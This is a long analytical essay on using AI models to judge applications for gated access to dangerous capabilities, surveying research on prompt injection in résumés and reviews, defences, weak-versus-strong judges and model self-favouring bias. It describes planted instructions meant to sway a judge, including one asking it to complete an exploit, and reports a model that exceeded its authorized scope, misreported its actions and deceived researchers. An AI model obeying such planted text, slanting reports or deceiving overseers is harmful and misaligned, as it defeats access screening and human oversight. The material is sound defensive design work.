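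Much more data is available from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software could read but people couldn't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instruction, only hidden material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues also call this injection, but it is closer to an ordinary false or padded claim, and checking the claim deals with it. The detector found hidden commands in only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400.

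In the dataset with the longest history, the share of applications with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned to look for hidden text.

Access programmes might receive more prompt injection attempts than employers do, because penetration testers know more about the technique than most jobseekers. An honest tester might plant a harmless instruction to check whether the developer's system is secure. A developer could avoid some of these cases by saying on the form that planted instructions are grounds for refusal, and by giving people who want to test the judge a separate way to ask.

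### How far planted text moves a score

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how a simple hidden instruction changed the scores that 12 models gave when reviewing 898 conference papers. With the instruction, GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% of the papers it had at first rated below 8 out of 10, and gave 1.8% of them at least an 8. Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76% of the papers it had at first rated below 8, and gave 71% of them at least an 8.

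Results for the same model could also vary widely between sets of papers. GPT-4o mini raised its score for 96% of the low-rated papers from one conference and 26% of those from another. A developer would therefore have to test its judge model on access requests.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised their scores, but they made fewer criticisms of roughly a third or more of the papers. Some of that may be chance, since a second review of the same paper can easily contain fewer criticisms anyway. If the effect is real, a reviewer who reads the judge's report on an access request would find fewer concerns to follow up, even though the score looked normal.

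Earlier studies differ on the size of the effect. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections could raise acceptance to 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any injection, so injections could raise their acceptance rates by less than five percentage points. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a general hidden instruction raised scores only modestly.

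A small average change in score can also hide large individual changes. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), score changes still had a standard deviation of 1.85 points for the review system with the smallest average change. The system's designers concluded from the reviews that planted text had strongly influenced every system they tested. For an access programme, the useful figure is the number of applications that cross the approval threshold, not the change in the average score.

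Even a 2% success rate leaves a substantial risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, 35 attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, so this would take about eight months. The developer would probably notice 35 applications from one firm, but it wouldn't notice an attacker testing drafts privately on a publicly available version of the same model.

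### Persuasion and machine-written prose

Rehearsal helps persuasive writers too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, review experiments in which changes to a paper shifted AI reviewers' judgments without strengthening its evidence. Authors could also use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to improve their scores. Wang and colleagues caution that a higher score after rewriting doesn't prove manipulation, because the new version may simply be clearer.

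The same is true of access requests. The judge's score should change if Ponte Velha rewrites a vague paragraph to name the systems it will test, because the judge then has more information, but not if the firm only adds warm sentences about patient safety. The developer can check this by adding such sentences to old applications and scoring them again. Scoring against specific criteria should help, as it did in Purdue's review of student applications.

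Models may also prefer the way other models write. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. People made the same choices without knowing who had written what. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the machine version:

| Subject of the text | Models chose the machine-written version | People chose the machine-written version |
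|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because machine-written text might be better, in which case people should have chosen it about as often as the models did. But only 13 people took part, and the models were from the GPT-4 era. The gap for films disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the texts. The models also chose between two texts, whereas an access judge would usually score one application at a time.

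If this preference carries over to access requests, applicants who draft with a model might gain an advantage unrelated to their risk. Laurito and colleagues call the price of a leading model a "gate tax" on people who need one to avoid discrimination. The tax would be small for most security firms. Drafting with a model also lets a front company with no experience produce a fluent account of penetration testing, so good prose is now very weak evidence of competence.

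Correcting the judging model makes more sense than banning machine-drafted applications, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt honest applicants who write in a second language. To measure how much wording affects the risk estimates, the developer can have several models reword old applications without changing any facts, then score all the versions. With a threshold of 0.1%, rewording that lowers the estimated risk from 0.12% to 0.08% turns a refusal into an approval.

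### Defences and where they stop

The simplest defence against injection is to put the applicant's text inside clearly marked fields and tell the judge to treat it only as evidence. Acelas and colleagues recommend marked fields for DNA screening. They take almost no effort to add and probably stop careless attempts, but they still depend on the model following the instruction. Leong found that defences written into the prompt worked for some models and not others, and that attackers could get round them.

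Software can also look for injected text before the judge reads it. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third found 87, but over 99% of its alarms were false. General detectors look for commands, but most of the hidden text looked like ordinary résumé content.

Zhang and colleagues did better by comparing what a person would see on the page with what software extracts from the file. Their cheaper method took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and about 86% of its flags were correct. The false alarms included decorative text and leftovers from file conversion. A developer could easily afford to run such a check on every attachment, but it wouldn't catch an instruction written in visible text.

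None of this is enough against a determined attacker. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which attackers beat all 12 defences by adapting to each one, with success rates above 90%.

A safer design assumes that injection will sometimes work and limits its effect. One model reads the application and copies facts such as the registration number, the clients' names and the number of certified testers into a fixed form. It can't recommend approval because the form has no field for a recommendation. Software rejects any entry of the wrong kind, and a second model assesses the risk from the completed form alone. This is similar to the division of work proposed earlier for hiding names, and it also keeps most of the persuasive prose away from the second model.

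The extracting model can still copy a falsehood, or follow an instruction planted in the application to enter five testers instead of two. A form also leaves out important explanations. If a cancer institute asks for help with influenza, its reason won't fit in a field for a number or a name, so a person may have to read it.

The next step is to check the extracted facts against records that the applicant doesn't control. Acelas and colleagues suggest basing each flag on claims that a tool has verified, instead of on the model's free-form answer. In their study, a source counted only if it existed independently of the customer and had editorial oversight. That is a good standard, but even some respectable databases contain text that their subjects supply, such as ORCID profiles, which scientists can edit themselves. The developer has to check who wrote each entry as well as who runs the database.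 It also has to check that the records belong to the right organization, because an applicant can pass itself off as another one, as the look-alike PathoSense firm did.

Finally, ordinary code can decide whether to approve an action, instead of a model. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) built an agent in which a model proposes actions such as sending a message or payment. Code allows an action only if the user's request or confirmation contains the recipient, the amount or whatever else determines whom the action affects. They tested it with 15 models, most of them small. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with about one in six against agents without a defence.

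With this protection, the agents completed 29% of their tasks under attack instead of 50%. It covered actions but not free text, so a planted sentence could still change the agent's written answer. An access judge mainly produces written assessments, so even if code stops it from opening an account, an applicant could still influence it to write a flattering report that persuades a reviewer to open one.

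Xu and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent's own model wrote the security policy that code enforced. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. An access programme should therefore have its staff write the conditions for approval. For Red Team Access, the code might require a match in the company register, a reply from the registered address and a confirmation from a client. An application would have to meet all of these conditions however well the judge scored it, and a bad score could still send it to a person.

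Code checks only what its programmers specified. Leong built such a gate for the file-deleting agents. It rejected all 750 forged, altered or otherwise invalid records and kept every deletion inside the permitted area. But when the request came from an agent with genuine permission, files inside that area were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. A real firm with bad intentions would pass such a check in the same way.

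Guerin and Guerin hide from the model whether their gate blocked an action, so the model can't keep adjusting its requests until one gets through. Applying the same secrecy to applicants would conflict with giving them reasons for a refusal. A reasonable compromise is to publish the checks that code carries out and keep the details of the judge's scoring private. An attacker gains little from knowing that the developer will phone the hospital, but could learn a lot from a list of the phrases that lowered the score.

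### Approval needs evidence the applicant didn't write

Text that the applicant controls should never be enough for approval, however convincing it is. The reason follows from how evidence changes the odds:

new odds of misuse = old odds × P(evidence | misuser) / P(evidence | honest applicant).

Suppose 95% of honest firms and 95% of misusers can submit a convincing description of a penetration-testing business. Because both groups are equally likely to submit one, reading it leaves the judge's estimate of an applicant's risk unchanged, at 0.1% for example. Now suppose the developer calls a hospital on its public number, and the hospital would confirm 90% of honest firms as contractors but only 9% of misusers. A misuser is one-tenth as likely as an honest firm to be confirmed, so a confirmation lowers the risk from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

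An applicant's text can still be evidence against the applicant. If Ponte Velha wrote that it sometimes tests systems before getting permission, the judge should believe the admission, because few applicants, honest or not, would invent it. The developer can also use the text to decide what to check. But if approval requires at least one fact from outside the application, neither a planted instruction nor a very persuasive essay is enough to secure it.

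This rule burdens honest newcomers. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 9,990 were honest. If one in ten of those had no independent record yet, the rule would hold up 999 honest applicants to stop at most ten misusers. Ponte Velha registered sixteen months ago. Had it applied five months earlier, it would have failed Anthropic's requirement of a year-old registration, even with the same founders and skills.

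A developer can reduce this burden by helping to create the missing evidence. It can phone a new firm's first client, or accept a reference from an established firm after contacting that firm directly. A lone researcher can report a vulnerability to a software maker, which can then confirm the report. These checks take staff time, and they work less well for people in countries where registries are poor or calls go unanswered.

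The developer could grant a firm with no clients Defense Access under close monitoring and count a few months of proper use as part of the firm's record. A patient attacker could also behave well for that long, so the firm should still need outside confirmation before it gets Red Team Access.

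## Whether the judge should be less capable than the systems it governs

A developer can use anything from a small, cheap model to the gated system itself as the judge. A model weaker than the gated system might seem safest. No one seems to have compared strong and weak judges on access requests, so most of the evidence comes from models judging exam answers, code and each other's writing. The closest test is the DNA customer study by Acelas and colleagues, in which the best and worst of ten configurations were only about six points apart.

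### Three meanings of "capable"

A capable judge could have any of three abilities:

- *Skill at judging documents and people.* It notices that a client reference confirms less than the applicant claims.
- *Technical knowledge of what a use would enable.* It knows that an exploit for one hospital's records system would also work at other hospitals.
- *The dangerous capability that the developer is gating.* It could write that exploit itself.

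An export-control officer can spot false papers and know what a missile part is for without being able to build a missile. These abilities are harder to separate in a language model, because training that improves one will often improve the others. Safeguards don't remove the dangerous capability, so a model that refuses to write exploits may still be able to write them for someone who bypasses its safeguards.

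A developer that wants a judge without the dangerous capability may therefore pick an older or smaller model, which may also be worse at reading documents.

### The case for a weaker judge

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A judge with the gated capability would itself need guarding | The developer can limit what the judge does and who sees its output |
| A model may have a stake in who gets access to its copies or successors | An older model from the same developer may have the same stake |
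| A weaker model is cheaper and easier to study | The savings are small, and attackers can study the model too |
| Judging an applicant doesn't require the gated capability | It may require technical knowledge that usually comes with that capability |

The judge needs guarding because it reads text from strangers. If Anthropic used Mythos as its judge and Ponte Velha were a front for criminals, the firm could attach a report containing a half-finished exploit and an instruction to complete it "for assessment". If the judge complied, the firm would get gated work before anyone had approved its application.

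This works only if the answer reaches the firm. A developer can close the obvious route by sending applicants only standard replies, but letting the judge write its own follow-up questions could reopen it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested planted instructions in business documents, describes a small leak of this kind, in which Claude Sonnet detected an attempt to extract confidential information but included the internal reference number in its note on the document.

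Cost is a weak reason to prefer a small model. In the DNA customer study, gathering the information on one customer cost between 6 and 68 cents depending on the model, and cost was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. A judge ten times as expensive as the most expensive of these models would still cost less than $7 per application, while a year of access in the earlier example was worth €50,000 to Ponte Velha and its clients.

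The more important argument for a weaker judge is that it is easier to study. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of approvals lead to misuse takes about 3,000 approvals without an incident, and a developer that changed its judge with every new release might never collect that many for any one model. But this is a reason to keep the same judge for a long time, however capable it is. A leading model kept as the judge for two years will be weaker than newer models by the end. Attackers will also have two years to learn how it judges requests, and if its weights are public, they can test requests on their own computers without the developer noticing.

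### A false update for 400 hospitals

Whether a judge needs the knowledge that comes with the gated capability depends on the application. Suppose all of Ponte Velha's documents are in order, and its technical plan includes testing whether an attacker could send a false software update to one hospital's patient-records system. A weak judge may see a routine test that the client has authorized, while a stronger one may notice that the update server belongs to the software's maker and also serves 400 other hospitals, none of which has agreed to the test.

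A judge that misses a possible attack through the update server would give the same estimate of the probability of misuse but greatly underestimate the possible damage. With €50 million at stake, the approval threshold was about 0.1%, so an applicant with a 0.05% chance of misuse would pass. If the attack could do €5 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and approving the same applicant would cost about €2.45 million on average.

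The developer could reduce its dependence on the judge's knowledge by asking on the application form who owns each system the test will touch, and how many other organizations rely on it. Even a modest model could then escalate any application that names an owner who isn't a client. This works for dangers the developer's staff thought of when they wrote the form, and a strong judge is most useful for the ones they missed.

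Suppose that Ponte Velha is a front company, and that its owners wrote the application with the best model on the market. A strong judge might find a contradiction that a weak one would miss, such as a test report that mentions software released after the test. But the owners could have had their model check for contradictions before they applied. Neither judge can tell from the text whether the hospital was ever a client. A strong judge therefore helps more with assessing the technical plan than with assessing the firm's honesty.

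The drafting problem also doesn't require a judge as strong as the gated system. New applicants don't have that system yet, so the judge has to match the best model they can get elsewhere. A judge as capable as the leading public models could do this and still be weaker than Mythos. The exceptions are applicants who already have gated access, such as those renewing it or moving up a tier.

### Weak models judging stronger ones

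Researchers have studied weak judges because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The best-known early test is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for answers to questions from nine datasets. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

One arrangement, called *consultancy*, resembles an access request because a single advocate makes its case and the judge can ask questions. When the advocate chose its own answer, the judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The advocate was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task, so judges that always believed it would usually have been correct. A judge that believed every applicant would be correct even more often, because nearly all applicants are honest,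 but it would also approve everyone who intended misuse.

Stronger models were generally better judges. But on questions about an article, every judge, including the weakest, Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article instead of relying on the advocate's quotes. An access judge should likewise get the register entry and the full test report, not just the applicant's summary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a related finding that human judges made many of their mistakes under consultancy because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

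Kenton and colleagues also tried *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge. Strong models solved programming and logic problems, and weaker models judged the solutions. In some runs the judge also received a critic's opinion, and the critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. With three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong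 solutions and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion.

Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable. An access programme could copy this by having a strong model look for problems in each application and a weaker judge check what it finds. However, five pairs are a small sample, and the tasks had answers that a computer could verify. A critic of Ponte Velha may only be able to say that the firm is young and has a police client. The judge can't turn those facts into a test, as it could with an input that makes a program fail.

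### How much the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker overseer's chances change as the gap grows. They had models play four games against each other and gave each model an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. These ratings measure skill at the game itself. Engels and colleagues found that a model's rating at a game could depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability the model can't play properly, then its rating rises with its ability, and above a higher level extra ability makes no difference.

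They used the fitted curves to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each stronger than the last and each checking the next, with whatever number of steps works best.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
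| Mafia | Identify the liar in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

None of these is an estimate of how often a weak judge would catch a dishonest applicant. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rules of a game can favour one side. But the same gap in general ability mattered far more in some games than in others, so a judge could be good enough for one part of an access decision and too weak for another. Extra ability may no longer help much with checking an employer or an email address, which would fit the narrow spread between the five models in the DNA customer study. The spread could also be narrow because the models were about equally capable.

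Stronger adversary models were no better at beating the overseer in Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code they won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. If this carries over to access requests, a front company that drafts with a better model would get a more workable attack plan but not necessarily a more convincing application.

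### Larger models and planted instructions

An applicant can also plant instructions for the judge in the application. The evidence is divided on whether stronger models reliably ignore these instructions. If they do, that is a good reason to use one as the judge.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on instructions planted in web pages. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time, large ones 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source models 0.6%. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* used documents more like an application. Claude Sonnet at its best caught nearly every planted instruction, while a Qwen model caught less than 85%. Claude did less well on plain falsifications, which is unsurprising because a false figure can look the same as a true one.

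*INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, found no such pattern. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three. A small model may sometimes look safe because it fails to carry out the planted task, but that is no advantage if it also fails at the real one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public hacking competition in which GPT-5 was, by contrast, among the more robust models. It concludes that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its raw capability does. For example, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than its Nova 1 Premier.

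A developer should therefore ignore size and test the particular model it plans to use, in the setup it plans to use. It should also consider which models attackers can practise on. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks developed against GPT-5, the most robust model it tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks developed against DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model.

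If the judge is weaker than the best public models, an attacker can perfect a planted instruction on one of those models and expect it to work on the judge. A judge that resists planted instructions better than any public model would be harder to attack this way, because the attacker could practise only on less resistant models. The gated system itself might be that resistant, though nobody outside the developer could confirm it in advance.

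### A judge with a stake in the result

The most speculative premise is that a model might care who gets access to its copies or successors. A judge could approve too many applicants because approval puts those systems into wider use, or reject researchers who want to look for flaws in its successor. The evidence covers only the milder possibility that models favour the company that made them.

Some language models favour the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means treating all companies alike and 1 means being entirely favourable to one's own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no partiality in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

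A judge's partiality could be hard to see in its report. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) had models list research papers for someone deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. One well-known paper argues that people can make a dull job more interesting, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the person would be leaving Anthropic. Each answer could look reasonable by itself. Similarly, an access judge could mention a critic's late company filing but omit the same fact about a friendly customer.

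Choosing a weaker judge doesn't obviously help. At all four companies whose models were partial, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. Finke and Casper caution that this could be a coincidence, or that newer models may be better at recognizing a test, but in either case an older model from the same developer isn't neutral.

Hiding the relevant names may work better. Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. The agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models and, in most tests, from their own company's models. Both agents became unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that just labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and that judges' preference for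 their own work disappeared when they judged blind.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for medical questions, where hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers. The results may differ because the judges in the medical study read whole answers, while those in the study of labels judged selections from a shared list, which have no writing style. A model may prefer its own style without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models also favoured other models from their own family, even when scoring against a rubric.

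An access programme has to deal with both effects. The developer can describe what the gated system does without naming it, which should weaken any bias the judge has towards the company. But if Ponte Velha drafts its application with Claude and a Claude model judges it, the prose will still be familiar to the judge. Having a different model copy the facts into a fixed form would remove most of that familiar prose.

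A developer can also test directly whether the judge has a stake in the decision by submitting the same application twice, once for access to the judge's own successor and once for access to an equally dangerous system from another company, and comparing the scores. The test should include some applicants who want to study the developer's models for faults, since a biased judge would be most likely to refuse them.

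### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason for caution about the newest models. The company cancelled the planned October release in September 2026 because the model fell short of its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the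 model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

Those two faults would be serious in a judge, because the developer relies on it to report truthfully which registers it searched and what it found. If the judge reports a search it never made, a reviewer who has only a minute will probably believe it. Software can catch an invented search by comparing the report with a log of the judge's searches, but it can't detect when the judge has played down a warning sign.

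The episode is weak evidence against capable judges in general. It concerns one model, OpenAI found the problem before release, and the predecessor that did better was also very capable. But it does show that a newer model can be more capable and less honest. A developer should therefore wait before making its latest model the judge, and test both how well it assesses applications and how truthfully it reports its own work.

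### Four designs

| Design | Premise it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model that the developer has tested for a long time | The judge needs guarding; a weaker model is easier to study | May miss what a technical plan makes possible |
| A narrow specialist trained only to sort or score cases | Judging doesn't require the gated capability; a weaker model is cheaper | Unreliable on unfamiliar applications |
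| A strong model without tools or authority | The judge needs guarding | Can still slant its report |
| A panel of models from several developers | The judge may have a stake | The models make many of the same mistakes |

An **older model** suits verification, where extra ability seems to help least. The developer should first check that it won't refuse the work, since OpenAI's o1 and o3, among others, often refused to screen the DNA customers. An older model may also be much worse at some parts of the job than at others. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested judges separately on eight points, including whether they noticed omissions and whether the length of a text swayed them. Smaller models fell behind larger ones in the same family by different amounts on different points. Noticing omissions matters most for access requests, because an applicant can leave out an awkward client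 without writing anything false.

A **specialist** model may have no dangerous capability to guard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, the decision model that sorted bank customers' messages, with general language models. It also tested sending each case to Jev first and to a language model only when needed. On six of the test sets, this cost 6% to 48% as much as using the best language model for every case, with accuracy from 1.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher. A full reading of an application costs so little that the saving matters mainly for large jobs, such as rescoring thousands of old applications. A specialist trained on past requests would also have no examples of a new kind of plan, such as the first to use a hospital's update server.

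The **strong model without tools or authority** is the only one of the four designs that directly addresses the argument for a strong judge. It reads the technical plan and fills in a form about what the plan would make possible, but it can't browse the web, contact the applicant or approve anything. Even if someone tricks it into completing an exploit, it can't pass the exploit on, provided that software rejects any entry that doesn't fit the form. The drawback is that the model can't look up who owns the update server, so it has to rely on what it knows or what another part of the system supplies.

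A panel makes sense as a check on loyalty, since the partial models each favored a different company. It is less useful for catching ordinary mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the combined verdict of three language models was never reliably better than the best single judge. When the language models used more reasoning, their combined verdict also repeated all 84 of Jev's confident errors. Some of those may be mistakes in the reference answers, but the complete agreement still weakens the case for relying on one model to catch what another misses.

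The look-alike company in the DNA customer study supports the same conclusion. The five models, each from a different developer, accepted the fake PathoSense in eight of ten runs, so at least three of them must have accepted it both with and without the added tools. A majority vote would have approved the company both times.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites one study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human raters better than one large judge did. In another it cites, only the largest judges agreed well with people. The choice between a panel and one large judge therefore probably depends on the task. A panel also means showing Ponte Velha's client reports to several competing AI companies, which the hospitals may not allow. A developer could limit this sharing by having an outside model recheck only a sample of decisions, with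 the confidential parts removed.

These designs can be combined. For Ponte Velha, an older model could copy the facts from the documents into a form, and software could check them against the company register. A strong model without tools would then read the technical plan with the firm's name removed. If its output mentioned the 400 other hospitals, the developer's staff could ask the maker of the records software whether it had agreed to the test.
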